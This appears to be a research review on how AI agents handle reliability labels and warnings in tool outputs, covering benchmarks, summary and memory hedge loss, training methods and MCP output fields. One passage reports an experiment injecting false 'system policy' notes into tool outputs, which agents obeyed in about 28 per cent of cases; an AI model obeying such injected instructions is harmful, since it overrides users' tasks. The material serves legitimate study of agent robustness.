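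The harness rejected any tool call that used a value from one of these tools. In the standard setting, it rejected between 0 and 7.4 per cent of attempted calls, depending on the model, including 0.3 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 1.9 per cent for GPT-5.4. This suggests that capable agents mostly avoided the tools or at least did not use their outputs in later calls.

The low rates do not prove that the warnings worked, because they are shares of all tool calls, and an agent that made little progress could also have a low rate. Qwen3-8B had only 0.1 per cent of its calls rejected, but it solved none of the tasks. The benchmark also did not test the same unreliable tools without warnings, and its overall rates do not show whether agents heeded "outdated" more than "estimate".

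Agents may also heed warnings less when their preferred tools stop working. In a harder setting, the harness replaced useful tools with faulty ones and left only one reliable route to the answer. The average rejection rate was 9.7 per cent even when all the replacements returned explicit errors. Since agents never passed an error message on as a value, most of the rejected values probably came from the tools with warnings. The reliable route was always available, though trying a doubtful tool can be sensible when there is no alternative.

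### Hints and verdicts

Toruk (2026), in *BekchiAI*, gave agents 459 tasks in which they had to decide whether to block or accept something that might be dangerous, such as a form entry that could contain a database attack. The agents could call a security scanner that returned "SUSPICIOUS" or "NO SIGNAL", but its output was only a hint. The scanner missed disguised attacks and flagged harmless text, so it was right only about 40 to 55 per cent of the time.

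The agents were clearly not copying the scanner. The four models were right in 82 to 99 per cent of cases, depending on the model and the type of task. There were only two possible decisions, so a model that was right 82 per cent of the time must have disagreed in at least 27 per cent of cases (82 − 55) with a scanner that was right 55 per cent of the time.

The word "hint" may not explain this result. The models could judge most of the text themselves, and they did not have to call the scanner. Toruk did not test them without the scanner or with the same output presented as a verdict. The scanner was also right only about half the time, so the models had almost no reason to defer to it. Wang and Vemuri's larger agents, by contrast, nearly always followed a tool that was more accurate than they were. A scanner with 80 per cent accuracy would be a better test, because an agent would have to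 decide when the advice was better than its own judgement.

### False policies in tool outputs

Waqas, Golthi and colleagues (2025), in *Assertion-Conditioned Compliance*, provide better evidence on whether tentative wording matters. They tested 11 models on 197 multi-step tasks, such as managing files, and added false suggestions about which operation to carry out. Some suggestions appeared in the user's message, with the same claim worded either confidently or tentatively. Agents carried out the suggested operation in 36.3 per cent of cases when the claim was confident and 27.7 per cent when it was tentative, and all 11 models complied less often with the tentative version. This is evidence that agents respond to such labels, although the label was in a user's message and not in a tool output.

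In another condition, the harness added a false "system policy" to the output of a successful tool call. For example, the note might say that policy required the agent to clear a temporary buffer, which would interfere with the user's task. Agents followed these notes in 27.8 per cent of cases on average, with rates for individual models ranging from 17.3 to 41.1 per cent. Under the rules that OpenAI and Anthropic have published for their own models, a model should treat a note like this as information, not as an instruction.

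Following the notes could lead agents to complete fewer tasks. Qwen3-14B completed 50.2 per cent of the tasks without them and 26.9 per cent with them. Agents could also complete a task but carry out an unwanted operation along the way. They still carried out the false policy in an average of 14.5 per cent of the tasks they completed both with and without the note.

The average of 27.8 per cent is only a rough measure of how often agents obeyed the note. It covers all 197 tasks, but agents saw the note only if they called a particular tool at the expected point, so the rate among agents that saw it was probably higher. However, some agents might have carried out the operation even without the note. The similar rate for hedged user claims does not show that agents trust tools and hesitant users equally, because the tool notes covered only operations that change data, while the user claims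 also covered read-only operations.

Waqas and colleagues always worded the tool's note as a firm rule, so their experiment doesn't show whether fewer agents would have cleared the buffer if they had written only that clearing it might help.

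## Do agents pass a label on to the user or to the next agent?

Agents often drop a label, or the doubt it expresses, before the claim reaches the person or program that relies on it. When they accept a false tool output, they rarely warn the user, and AI summaries tend to leave out hedges and caveats. Most of the evidence covers one step at a time, and much of it concerns caveats in ordinary text rather than labels on tool outputs.

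### One stock count, four handoffs

The stock query in the first section returned a count of 240 lamps, dated 12 November and covering three of five warehouses. Suppose the manager's agent delegates that query to a second agent and keeps notes between sessions. The count then goes through four handoffs. The tool returns it to the second agent, which summarises it for the first. The first agent stores the summary in its memory, and a week later it answers the manager from that memory.

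The label can survive a handoff intact, but it can also become weaker, come loose from its claim or disappear.

| Label | Possible wording | What the next reader can tell |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | "Three of five warehouses held 240 lamps on 12 November" | How old the count is and how much is missing |
| Weakened | "Stock is probably about 240 lamps" | That the number is uncertain, but not why |
| Detached | "There are 240 lamps. Some stock records are incomplete." | That something is missing, but not whether it affects this count |
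| Lost | "There are 240 lamps" | Nothing about reliability |

Losses compound, because a later step cannot restore a missing label without going back to the source. The last three handoffs each involve rewriting. If each one independently keeps the label 90 per cent of the time, the label reaches the manager in 73 per cent of cases (0.9³). At 70 per cent per step, it arrives in 34 per cent of cases.

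In the first handoff, from tool to agent, the harness usually copies the tool output into the agent's context word for word, so the main risk is that the tool never attached a label.

### Doubt that never leaves the tool

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* that this omission is built into how agents and tools communicate. A search engine accepts a query, and a program that reads structured data accepts a value for each field. These formats carry the sender's decision but not how close the sender came to a different one. They use the term "confidence laundering" for when a component passes on an uncertain decision as a well-formed output and the next component relies on it too much.

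In one of their examples, an agent chooses among three search queries. It might give them probabilities of 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02, or of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30. The entropy of the choice, which measures how evenly the probability is spread, is 0.33 bits in the first case and 1.58 bits in the second, almost the maximum for three options. The agent sends the first query in both cases, so any estimate of risk based on the query alone must be the same for both.

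This shows that doubt can be lost at a handoff, but not how often the loss matters. The next component usually has other information, such as the original question or a second set of results, and can sometimes use it to work out that a decision was doubtful.

To measure the loss, Shi and colleagues had a very small model, Qwen-1.5B, answer HotpotQA questions with a web search tool. They sampled 20 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, and counted a question as uncertain if the answers were widely spread. They tested how well a predictor could identify the uncertain questions when given each of four kinds of handoff. In the table, AUROC is the chance that the predictor ranks an uncertain question above one that isn't uncertain, so guessing scores 0.5.

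| What the predictor received | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 0.618 | 70.3% |
| Answer and an uncertainty score | 0.667 | 76.7% |
| Answer and a description of the doubt in words | 0.785 | 79.2% |
| Answer and the model's internal states | 0.874 | 89.3% |

The accuracy figures look better than they are. In a related analysis of 600 questions, about 79 per cent counted as highly uncertain. If the mix was similar here, a predictor that always guessed "uncertain" would have matched the one that read the description. The AUROC figures, which are not inflated by this imbalance, show a clear advantage for internal states.

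They argue against relying on a single score because it can indicate a risk without indicating the cause or the remedy. Suppose an agent must name the country where the composer of the soundtrack for *The Dark Knight* was born. The film had two composers, Hans Zimmer and James Newton Howard, but a summary might mention only Zimmer, who was born in Germany. The agent could not tell from a score of 0.6 on that summary that there was a second composer. It also could not tell from a score of 0.6 on the lamp count whether to repeat an old query or contact the two missing warehouses. Scores are also hard to combine over several steps when the risk at each step has a different cause.

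The argument is sound, but the experiment does not test it. The researchers used a single number, the spread of the sampled answers, to decide which questions were uncertain. Passing on that number would have identified the uncertain questions perfectly. The result shows that the internal states held information missing from the score tested, not that no score could hold it. The spread also measures consistency rather than accuracy, so a model that gave the same wrong answer 20 times would count as certain.

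Shi and colleagues propose attaching "latent uncertainty" to each handoff, the part of a model's internal state that reflects how uncertain the model is. The simplest version uses a probe to turn that state into a score, which has the same limits as other scores. A richer version adds a few vectors (lists of numbers) to the next model's input, and the fullest version passes on part of the internal state directly.

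Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the developer needs access to the model's internals, which commercial models often do not provide, and that the sending and receiving models must be compatible. People cannot read the result, so the researchers recommend adding a readable summary when someone needs to inspect it. The proposal also applies only to tools that are themselves models. An inventory database, for example, has no internal uncertainty to pass on, and a few words can fully state its date and coverage.

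In a separate comparison, Shi and colleagues found that some signal of uncertainty made the next component less overconfident for every model they evaluated. But the comparison of the four handoffs measured only whether a predictor could detect doubt, not whether an agent would make better decisions if it received internal states instead of a clear sentence.

### What summaries leave out

When an agent summarises a tool output, whether the label reaches the user or the next agent depends on what the summarising model treats as important. *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models, now old, with the original scientific texts. Most of the models stated results more broadly than the originals did, even when the prompt asked for accuracy. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B did so in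 26 to 73 per cent of cases.

In a direct comparison, the odds that a summary contained a broad generalisation were 4.85 times as high for the models as for people. The difference in frequency is smaller than the difference in odds. If 10 per cent of the human summaries had overgeneralised, for example, the same odds ratio would give 35 per cent for the models, which is 3.5 times as often.

A hedge can also disappear gradually over several rewrites, none of which looks like a serious mistake. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) gives a medical example in which the wording about fluid around the lungs changes from "could be" to "may be present" to "are present". The medical texts had about three times as many hedges per 100 words as the study's other set of texts, so they had more hedges to lose through repeated paraphrasing.

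Informal hedges may be especially likely to get dropped. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) found that compressing transcripts of Japanese videos tended to remove conversational hedges, while formal ones became relatively more prominent. If agents follow the same pattern, they would be more likely to drop the hedge from a colleague's "I think we've got about 240" than from "estimated stock: 240".

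*Possible or Definite?* (2026) tests summaries that clinicians use when handing over patients. It first checks whether a diagnosis is still in the summary, then whether its level of uncertainty has changed, because dropping a claim is a different fault from making it sound more certain. It also counts cases where a summary makes a firm diagnosis sound doubtful.

In *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how such losses affect a decision. They used 300 management reports from quarterly filings and 297 earnings call transcripts, all from large US companies. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5 read each text and judged whether the company's outlook was bearish, neutral or bullish. The models then made the same judgement from a summary about 4 per cent as long.

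Models do not always give the same answer twice, so the researchers also had them reread the full text. The table shows how often the judgement changed, averaged over the two models.

| What the model read the second time | Filings | Earnings calls |
|---|---|---|
| The full text again | 7.0% | 5.7% |
| A plain summary | 31.5% | 24.9% |
| A summary written to preserve context | 21.2% | 22.1% |
| The better supported of two such summaries | 19.5% | 19.9% |

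The judgement changed more than four times as often with plain summaries as on a reread. To find out why, Lee and colleagues broke the texts into single facts and separated headline results from context, such as caveats, comparisons and offsetting news. In filings, context made up 25 per cent of the facts in the original but 9 per cent in the plain summaries. Earnings calls were shorter, and their summaries kept more of the context.

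The researchers then added the missing context back to summaries that had changed the judgement. This restored the original judgement for 37 per cent of the filings, compared with 16 to 19 per cent when they added the same number of routine or random facts. Missing context therefore seems to explain roughly a fifth of the changed judgements, beyond the benefit of having more facts. The evidence from earnings calls is weaker because the gap was smaller, at 33 per cent compared with 19 to 27 per cent.

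Asking for summaries that kept the context produced most of the improvement. In the last row of the table, an agent compared summaries by two models with the source and chose the one the source supported best, but this did not do significantly better, in the statistical sense, than a single context-preserving summary. Lengthening the summaries to as many as 40 points did not fully solve the problem either. In a test on 150 documents, the judgement still changed much more often than it did on a reread.

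A changed judgement may be a better one, because the model may have misjudged the full text. But Lee and colleagues offer some evidence that plain summaries make judgements worse. They measured how well a commercial product's forecasts of share returns ranked companies by their later returns. Forecasts from their chosen summaries scored 8.3 per cent higher than forecasts from the full texts and 23.8 per cent higher than forecasts from plain summaries, which implies that the plain summaries scored about 13 per cent lower than the full texts.

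In about a quarter of cases, two models' summaries of the same document also led to different judgements. An agent that receives only one summary has no sign that the other would have changed the judgement.

### From a summary to a stored memory

Memory systems often "consolidate" conversations and results by rewriting them as short facts for later use. *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) found that consolidation turned casual, hedged remarks into confident, dated statements, which agents then acted on. The agents responded to how confident the wording was rather than to the source. They could not check the original remark because it was no longer in their context.

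The added date may make matters worse, because dates strongly influenced the models in Murshed's experiment. Suppose a memory system stores the 12 November lamp count on 3 December and records it as "3 December: 240 lamps in stock". The count now looks three weeks newer than it is. A stored fact should therefore include the date of the observation.

Some cues are harder to preserve because they are not separate words. "The Leeds warehouse is storing our lamps" suggests a temporary arrangement, while "The Leeds warehouse stores our lamps" suggests a lasting one. *Memory Consolidation Flattens the Temporal Shape of User Facts* (2026) examines whether memory systems keep this kind of cue. It found that two existing memory tests, LoCoMo and LongMemEval, include temporary statements but have no question that depends on noticing that they are temporary. An agent could therefore lose the cue without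 lowering its score on either test.

Consolidation can also put a database record and a supplier's guess into the same list of facts without showing which is authoritative. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (2026) isolates this problem by varying the source's authority while keeping the claim and the later task the same. In *Silence Is Endorsement*, Hu (2026) found that ordinary summarising and memory compression can remove an "unverified" mark, and that later decisions then change.

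### What reaches the user

*Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* has the largest count of warnings from agents to users. It covers answers in which agents had adopted false content from the search tool or the code executor. The tool outputs had no labels, so the count measures how often agents disclosed a problem they might have found themselves, not how often they passed on a tool's warning.

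Agents warned the user in 1,085 of 25,659 such answers, or 4.2 per cent. Muse-Glimmer-30B gave 727 of those warnings, all in the search task, where it warned in 53.3 per cent of its adopting answers. Without that model, the rate was 1.5 per cent. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave more than half of the remaining warnings, and without both models the rate was 0.7 per cent. Four of the 14 models gave no warnings in the search task.

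The two Qwen models whose reasoning often mentioned a conflict warned the user in only 13 of the 1,929 runs in which they adopted a plausible false value. Failing to notice the false content therefore can't be the only reason models don't warn users.

These figures leave out some of the more open answers, because a search-task answer that gave both the true and the false value without choosing between them did not count as adoption. In the code task, agents were told to end with a line giving a number rounded to three decimal places, so they could add a warning but were not prompted to. Even so, *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* gives little reason to expect an agent to volunteer its doubts. None of Muse's 37 adopting answers in the code task that the researchers could assess included a warning, which suggests that a habit of giving warnings may not carry over between tools.

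An agent can express doubt with phrases such as "I think" and "it is likely." *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) tests whether models use such phrases consistently. A model is consistent if it uses "likely" at a similar level of its own confidence each time, even if people mean something different by the word.

They estimated a model's confidence in a sentence by sampling more answers to the same question:

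confidence = 1 − (share of the new answers that contradict the sentence)

If 4 of 20 new answers contradict a sentence, the confidence in that sentence is 0.8. The level of confidence that a phrase stands for is the average over all the sentences that contain it. The researchers calculated these averages for 13 models on 11 sets of questions.

Within one set of questions, the average confidence behind each phrase was fairly stable. The average from one part of a set differed from the model's confidence in new sentences from the same set by 0.08 to 0.16, depending on the model. When the new sentences came from a different set, the difference was 0.12 to 0.29. For GPT-5, it rose from 0.11 to 0.26. A user who learned what an agent meant by "probably" in answers about history might therefore misread the word in the same agent's answers about science.

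Different phrases also stood for similar levels of confidence. Within a set of questions, the standard deviation of the phrases' averages was only 8 to 29 per cent of their mean. Most models ranked their phrases in a fairly consistent order across sets, but much of that consistency came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. When Liu and Cohan left out unhedged sentences, the rank correlation between sets fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. Larger models used their phrases more consistently but did not separate levels of confidence any better.

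A user therefore learns more from whether a model hedges than from which hedge it uses. The experiment concerned the models' confidence in their own answers. An agent reporting uncertainty in a tool's output has an easier option, because it can repeat the label instead of translating it.

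## Can prompts and training teach agents to use labels well?

Prompts can make agents somewhat more careful with false tool outputs, sometimes without reducing accuracy when the outputs are correct. Training has had mixed results. Most of it has taught agents to resist bad outputs or to state their own confidence more accurately, rather than to use labels. The clearest attempt to train label use worked well, but it involved old models that read labelled documents and did not call tools.

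### Three prompts for handling conflicts

*Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* tested three extra instructions on six models. "Compare" told the agent to check the main claim in a tool output against its own knowledge and the limits of the task. "Verify" told it to check again if an output conflicted with what it knew and, in the search task, to look for an independent source. "Disclose" told it to describe any conflict to the user and say which claim it had used.

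The table shows how each instruction changed the results, in percentage points. Accuracy is for correct tool outputs, and adoption is for plausible false ones.

| Tool | Instruction | Accuracy | Adoption rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Compare | −3.3 | −5.3 |
| Search | Verify | −0.1 | −4.0 |
| Search | Disclose | −0.9 | −2.9 |
| Sub-agent | Compare | −4.5 | −9.8 |
| Sub-agent | Verify | +1.8 | −4.0 |
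| Sub-agent | Disclose | −1.8 | −1.0 |
| Code executor | Compare | +0.2 | −9.0 |
| Code executor | Verify | +0.1 | −9.8 |
| Code executor | Disclose | +0.1 | −1.6 |

The accuracy column is necessary because an agent can also adopt fewer false outputs by doubting everything. If these six models ignored every search result, their adoption rate would be zero, but their accuracy would fall from 94 to about 53 per cent.

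"Verify" offered the best balance, since it reduced adoption with all three tools at almost no cost. "Compare" was more expensive. Suppose that a share *q* of search outputs are false, and that every adoption it prevents becomes a correct answer, which is the best case. It then breaks even when

5.3*q* = 3.3(1 − *q*)

which gives *q* = 0.38. Few search tools are wrong that often.

Almost all of that drop in accuracy came from Qwen3-30B. With "compare", its accuracy on correct search results fell from 90.7 to 71.5 per cent, while the other five models barely changed. Qwen also received the planted false answer on only 204 of the 418 questions, compared with an average of about 378 under the original prompt, probably because it had started answering from memory instead of searching.

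An agent can compare an output only with what it already knows. "Compare" reduced the adoption of false claims about famous novels from 33.0 to 11.4 per cent, but it also reduced accuracy on correct summaries from 60.0 to 49.5 per cent. For papers published after the models' training data ended, adoption of false claims fell only from 58.2 to 54.1 per cent. A reliability label would be most useful for such papers, because the agent has little other information with which to judge the output.

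The search test may understate the value of "verify", because a second search usually returned the same planted answer. The effects varied between models. In the code task, "verify" reduced GPT-5.4-nano's adoption rate by 29.1 points but had no clear effect on Gemma-4-31B's. "Disclose" raised Muse-Glimmer-30B's adoption of false summaries by 11.5 points.

None of these instructions mentions labels. Prompts that do mention them have had mixed results. One increased the influence of reliability grades by a few points, while another led a model to rely on confidence scores and reach wrong answers.

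### Training on false search results

The same study tested several ways of training models to resist false search results. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce example runs. Preference optimisation uses pairs of responses to the same situation and makes the model more likely to produce the better one. Reinforcement learning has the model produce its own answers and makes those that earn a higher reward more likely.

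One version of supervised fine-tuning used 194 successful runs with correct search results. A "recovery" version added 64 runs in which Qwen3-30B had resisted a false result. Preference optimisation used 327 pairs of responses, in which the preferred response resisted a false result and the other adopted it. Reinforcement learning used 452 questions and rewarded only correct answers. Each question appeared in one prompt with correct results and in another with false ones.

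The table shows the changes in percentage points, again with accuracy for correct results and adoption for false ones.

| Training | Qwen3-30B: accuracy | Qwen3-30B: adoption | GPT-OSS-20B: accuracy | GPT-OSS-20B: adoption | Gemma-4-31B: accuracy | Gemma-4-31B: adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | −1.2 | −1.2 | −11.0 | +12.1 | −7.2 | −6.1 |
| Supervised, with recovery | −2.2 | −4.5 | −8.9 | +9.7 | −3.6 | +4.4 |
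| Preference optimisation | −1.7 | −4.8 | −0.7 | −1.4 | −0.2 | −1.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | −0.7 | −2.5 | +0.2 | +2.4 | 0.0 | +0.8 |

Supervised fine-tuning did the most harm. It made GPT-OSS-20B less accurate when tool results were correct and more likely to adopt false ones, even when the training examples included successful resistance to false results. This is possibly because Qwen had produced all the examples, so the other two models were learning to imitate another model's behavior.

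Preference optimisation reduced adoption for all three models, but only Qwen's reduction was clearly larger than chance. Reinforcement learning produced no change that was clearly larger than chance. Its reward was sensible, since it favoured correct answers whether the search results were true or false. But the results carried no labels, so the model mostly had to recognise a false answer from its own knowledge or because the answer was absurd. When it had neither clue, the reward couldn't teach it to tell false results from true ones. The training was also short, with a single pass through 904 prompts.

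The researchers also tried distillation on Gemma-4-12B. In this method, a "student" model learns to match a "teacher" model's word probabilities. Accuracy with correct results fell from 93.1 per cent to between 58.6 and 73.0 per cent, and adoption rose slightly, from 79.1 per cent to between 80.6 and 82.2 per cent.

These adoption rates cover only runs in which the false answer reached the agent. That happened on 359 of the 418 questions before training, but on only 91 to 180 afterwards. As a share of all 418 questions, adoption would have fallen from 68 per cent to between 18 and 35 per cent, and the training would have looked successful despite the damage seen in accuracy with correct results.

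### Changing the model's activations

Steering changes a model's behaviour without retraining it, by adding a fixed pattern to its internal activations as it writes. The researchers calculated this pattern as the average difference between a model's activations after false and correct code outputs on 200 arithmetic problems. They then added it at several strengths while the model solved 100 other problems.

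At a low strength, this helped Qwen3-30B. Its adoption rate fell from 58 to 45 per cent, its accuracy with false outputs rose from 23 to 29 per cent, and it still solved every problem when the outputs were correct. At four times that strength, adoption fell to 3 per cent, but accuracy with correct outputs dropped to 10 per cent.

The other models did not improve in the same way. At the highest strength, GPT-OSS-20B's adoption rate fell from 46 to 31 per cent, but the share of runs without a usable answer rose from 23 to 41 per cent. Gemma-4-31B's accuracy with false outputs fell from 17 to 7 per cent at the low strength that had helped Qwen. When the researchers reversed the pattern, its accuracy rose as high as 36 per cent.

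This kind of steering can make an agent more suspicious in general, but it does not help the agent decide which outputs to doubt, because the steering is the same whether an output is true or false.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

An agent could also learn to report how likely its own answer is to be right. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) first tested how tools affect this confidence in a small model, Qwen2.5-3B. They compared three versions of the model (without tools, with tools, and after reinforcement learning in tool use) on questions that all three got wrong.

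Search made the model more confident in its wrong answers. On one set of factual questions, its average confidence when wrong rose from 87.9 per cent without tools to 94.8 per cent after training with search. Running code had the opposite effect, and confidence fell from 97.1 to 89.0 per cent on a set of mathematics problems. Xuan and colleagues suggest this is because faulty code often produces an error message, while a search nearly always returns something that seems to support the answer.

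That explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not isolate the effect of the type of tool, because the search agents answered factual questions and the code agents did mathematics. The code agents were still very overconfident. Lower confidence after running code also would not necessarily protect an agent from a code executor that returns the wrong number without an error.

Xuan and colleagues then trained search agents to state a confidence *q* between 0 and 1 with each answer. Their reward was

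1 + *β*₁(1 − (1 − *q*)²) if the answer is right

−*β*₂*q*² if the answer is wrong

where *β*₁ and *β*₂ set how much confidence matters. If both are 1, an agent that states a confidence of 0.9 earns 1.99 when it is right and loses 0.81 when it is wrong. A wrong answer with a confidence of 0.1 costs only 0.01. When *β*₁ and *β*₂ are equal, an agent whose answer has a probability *p* of being right earns the most on average by stating *q* = *p*.

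An earlier reward gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then subtracts the squared difference between that score and the stated confidence *q*. It also favours accurate confidence, but it gives the agent little reason to improve on hard questions. If the agent's chance of being right is *p* and it states *q* = *p*, its average reward is *p*², so raising *p* from 0.1 to 0.2 adds only 0.03. Under the newer reward, with both *β* values at 1, the average is *p* + *p*², and the same improvement adds 0.13.

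The results fit this calculation. The table shows accuracy and calibration error (the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy) on factual questions from a set not used in training.

| Reward | Qwen2.5-3B: accuracy | Qwen2.5-3B: error | Qwen2.5-7B: accuracy | Qwen2.5-7B: error | Qwen3-4B: accuracy | Qwen3-4B: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No confidence term | 34.8% | 0.610 | 40.7% | 0.441 | 42.2% | 0.287 |
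| Earlier confidence reward | 21.2% | 0.027 | 24.4% | 0.050 | 33.1% | 0.036 |
| New confidence reward | 36.6% | 0.192 | 40.9% | 0.150 | 41.8% | 0.106 |

The earlier reward produced the best calibration, but partly because the agents gave more wrong answers with low confidence. The new reward reduced calibration error by about two-thirds with almost no change in accuracy. This improvement carried over from a fixed copy of Wikipedia to live web search. In mathematics, the improvement was smaller on the hardest problems, where calibration error on one set fell from 0.687 to 0.519.

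A better-calibrated agent gives its user more useful warnings. But the search results in this training had no labels, so the agents did not learn to adjust their confidence in response to labels. Pal and colleagues' experiments also suggest that better calibration may do little to change how agents act.

### Training on faulty tools

Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRobustBench*, used domain randomisation, a robotics method that varies training conditions widely so that real conditions are less likely to be unfamiliar. They trained Qwen2.5-3B with reinforcement learning on about 4,000 tool-calling tasks with altered inputs, including typing errors, duplicate tool names, and tools whose names suggested low cost or high speed while their descriptions indicated the opposite.

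The training contained no failed tool calls, but in some test tasks the agent's first call returned an error, such as a timeout or a refusal of access, and the agent then had another turn. These errors reduced accuracy by 31.5 points for a model trained in the same way on unaltered tasks, and by 23.1 points for the new model. The training therefore cut the loss of accuracy from these unfamiliar errors by about 27 per cent, without reducing accuracy on ordinary tasks.

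Most of this gain seems to have come from the agent giving up less often, and there is little sign that it understood the errors better. The number of failed tasks fell from 808 to 702. Failures in which the agent made no further call fell from 380 to about 240, while those with a wrong call rose from 428 to about 462.

The scoring also favoured persistence. It gave credit for a correct repeated call after any of the six errors, including a refusal of access, where retrying may be the wrong response.

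The tasks with misleading tool names come closer to testing label use, although the tool descriptions covered cost and speed rather than reliability. Agents often chose a tool because its name sounded efficient, even when its description listed a higher cost. Training on the other kinds of alteration raised accuracy on these tasks from 18.8 to 23.0 per cent, and including misleading tools in the training raised it to 30.3 per cent.

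### Models trained on supplied labels

*Not All Contexts Are Equal* trained models to use labels. Its training set had about 15,000 examples in which each retrieved document was graded "high", "medium" or "low" for how well it matched the question. Given the correct answers, GPT-3.5 wrote explanations that referred to the grades, and the models learned to reproduce these explanations.

The table shows the share of questions that LLaMA-2-7B, now a very old model, answered correctly. In the second set, many documents were outdated or irrelevant. In the third set, three of every four news articles were fake, and all the fakes had a "low" grade.

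| Version of the model | HotpotQA | Recent events | News with fakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, no grades shown | 28.0% | 43.3% | 17.9% |
| Untrained, grades shown | 37.6% | 48.6% | 21.3% |
| Trained without grades, grades shown | 37.2% | 58.9% | 38.3% |
| Trained with grades, grades shown | 50.9% | 82.6% | 44.2% |

The last two rows are the fairest comparison because both versions trained on similar questions. The version trained with grades did better by 5.9 to 23.7 points. Some of that gain may come from the written explanations, which the other version's training data lacked. The training grades reflected only relevance, but the skill transferred to the last two tests, which also took account of a document's date or source.

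This is good evidence that training can make a model respond to a simple label, but weaker evidence that the model learned how far to trust one. Because every fake article had a "low" grade, a model could do well on that test by favouring the highest grade without checking whether the article deserved it. Unlike an agent, the model also couldn't search again.

Two studies described earlier come close to training label use. Vinod and colleagues trained a small agent to act on confidence and support scores, and Schuster and colleagues trained a model to keep its source preferences when a claim was repeated. Search agents are usually trained differently. According to *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026), several prominent systems mainly reward correct final answers and don't explicitly reward checking whether sources are independent.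 *SOAR* (2026) rewards agreement between an agent's claims and its evidence. An agent could earn this kind of reward by accurately repeating a false page. SOAR's training used mainly Wikipedia, and the paper left deliberately false sources to future work.

### What training for label use would need

Rewarding an agent for distrust would not teach it to use labels. Suppose a tool returns 100 outputs, of which 80 are true and 20 false. Its labels are useful but imperfect, with 16 of the false outputs and 8 of the true ones graded "low" and the rest graded "high". When the agent answers without using the tool's output, it is right half the time, whatever the output's grade. The table compares three policies.

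| Policy | False outputs rejected | Correct answers when the output is false | Correct answers overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept every output | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 80 of 100 |
| Reject every output | 20 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 50 of 100 |
| Accept only "high" outputs | 16 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 84 of 100 |

When agents are rewarded for rejecting false tool outputs, an agent that rejects every output scores best, even though it gives the fewest correct answers. Rewarding correct answers does not fix this if all the training outputs are false, because rejecting everything still scores best. An agent that uses the labels scores best only when the reward covers both true and false outputs.

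Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, found the same failure when they trained models to debate trivia questions. After training only on examples of resisting wrong arguments, Llama-3.1-70B accepted corrections to its wrong answers in 13.7 per cent of cases, down from 61.5 per cent before. Training on a balanced mix of resisting and accepting raised this to 68.7 per cent, and raised the share of cases in which the model kept a correct answer against a wrong argument from 54.5 to 80.4 per cent. Yet on a separate test that contained only misinformation, the model trained only to resist looked better, adopting 15.1 per cent of the false claims compared with 22.7 per cent for the balanced model.

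Even the balanced training did not teach models to use expressed confidence as a label. When Stengel-Eskin and colleagues analysed a smaller model, they found that its decision to switch answers depended on the probability it gave each answer, and that the other speaker's apparent confidence had no significant effect. That may have been reasonable, because the speakers were told to argue persuasively whether or not they were right, so their confidence would have carried no information about correctness.

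Training labels should be informative but fallible. If "low" always means false, the agent can learn to obey the label without using its own knowledge, and if labels are random, it should learn to ignore them. A harness that creates the false outputs can easily label them with any chosen accuracy, because it has a record of which ones are false. Labels for real documents are harder to obtain. *CrEst* (2025) avoids manual labeling by estimating credibility from agreement between documents, but that method could give a high score to a false claim that many pages have copied.

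The same content should also appear with different labels. Otherwise the agent might learn to recognise the style of false outputs, or to discount any output that has a reliability field. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) describes a similar problem, in which an agent learns to call a tool because of an irrelevant cue. Rewarding correct answers may not remove the habit, because the agent can ignore the unnecessary result and still answer correctly.

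In the example, an agent that uses the labels gets only four more answers right than one that accepts every output, so the training signal is weak. If half of the outputs were false and the labels were equally accurate, the advantage would rise to 17.5 answers per 100. But an agent trained on that mix might expect half of all tool outputs to be wrong. Varying the error rate between tasks, and telling the agent the rate, could help it learn to adjust how much it trusts each tool.

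A reward for correct answers would still not credit agents for passing labels on to the user. An agent that weighs a "low" grade sensibly but states its answer as fact would receive the full reward, so the reward would also have to give credit for telling the user about the uncertainty.

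## How should tools and the software around the agent carry labels?

The main standard for connecting agents to tools has an error flag but no field for confidence or verification, so developers who want such labels have to design their own. When a program can check a label, such as an expiry time, the software around the agent can act on it without relying on the model. Labels that need judgement still have to reach the model, and the evidence supports using few of them and attaching each to a particular claim.

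### What a standard tool output can express

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting agents to tools. A developer offers a tool through a program called a server, and a client inside the harness calls the tool and receives its output. In July, Model Context Protocol (2026) reported nearly half a billion downloads a month for its main software libraries.

Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) sets the rules for tool outputs. A server can return ordinary text, structured data in JSON, or both. It can also publish an output schema, which lists the structured data's required fields and their types. The server must follow this schema, and the client should check that it does.

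| Field | What it expresses | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| `isError` | Whether the tool failed to carry out the call | Whether a retry would help |
| `resultType` | Whether the call has finished or needs more input | Whether the data is complete |
| `structuredContent` | The data itself | Whether the data is true |
| `outputSchema` | The names and types of the data's fields | Whether the values are right |
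| `priority` | How important the content is, from 0 to 1 | How likely it is to be right |
| `lastModified` | When the content last changed | Whether anyone has checked it |
| Tool annotations | What the tool does, such as changing data | How reliable its outputs are |

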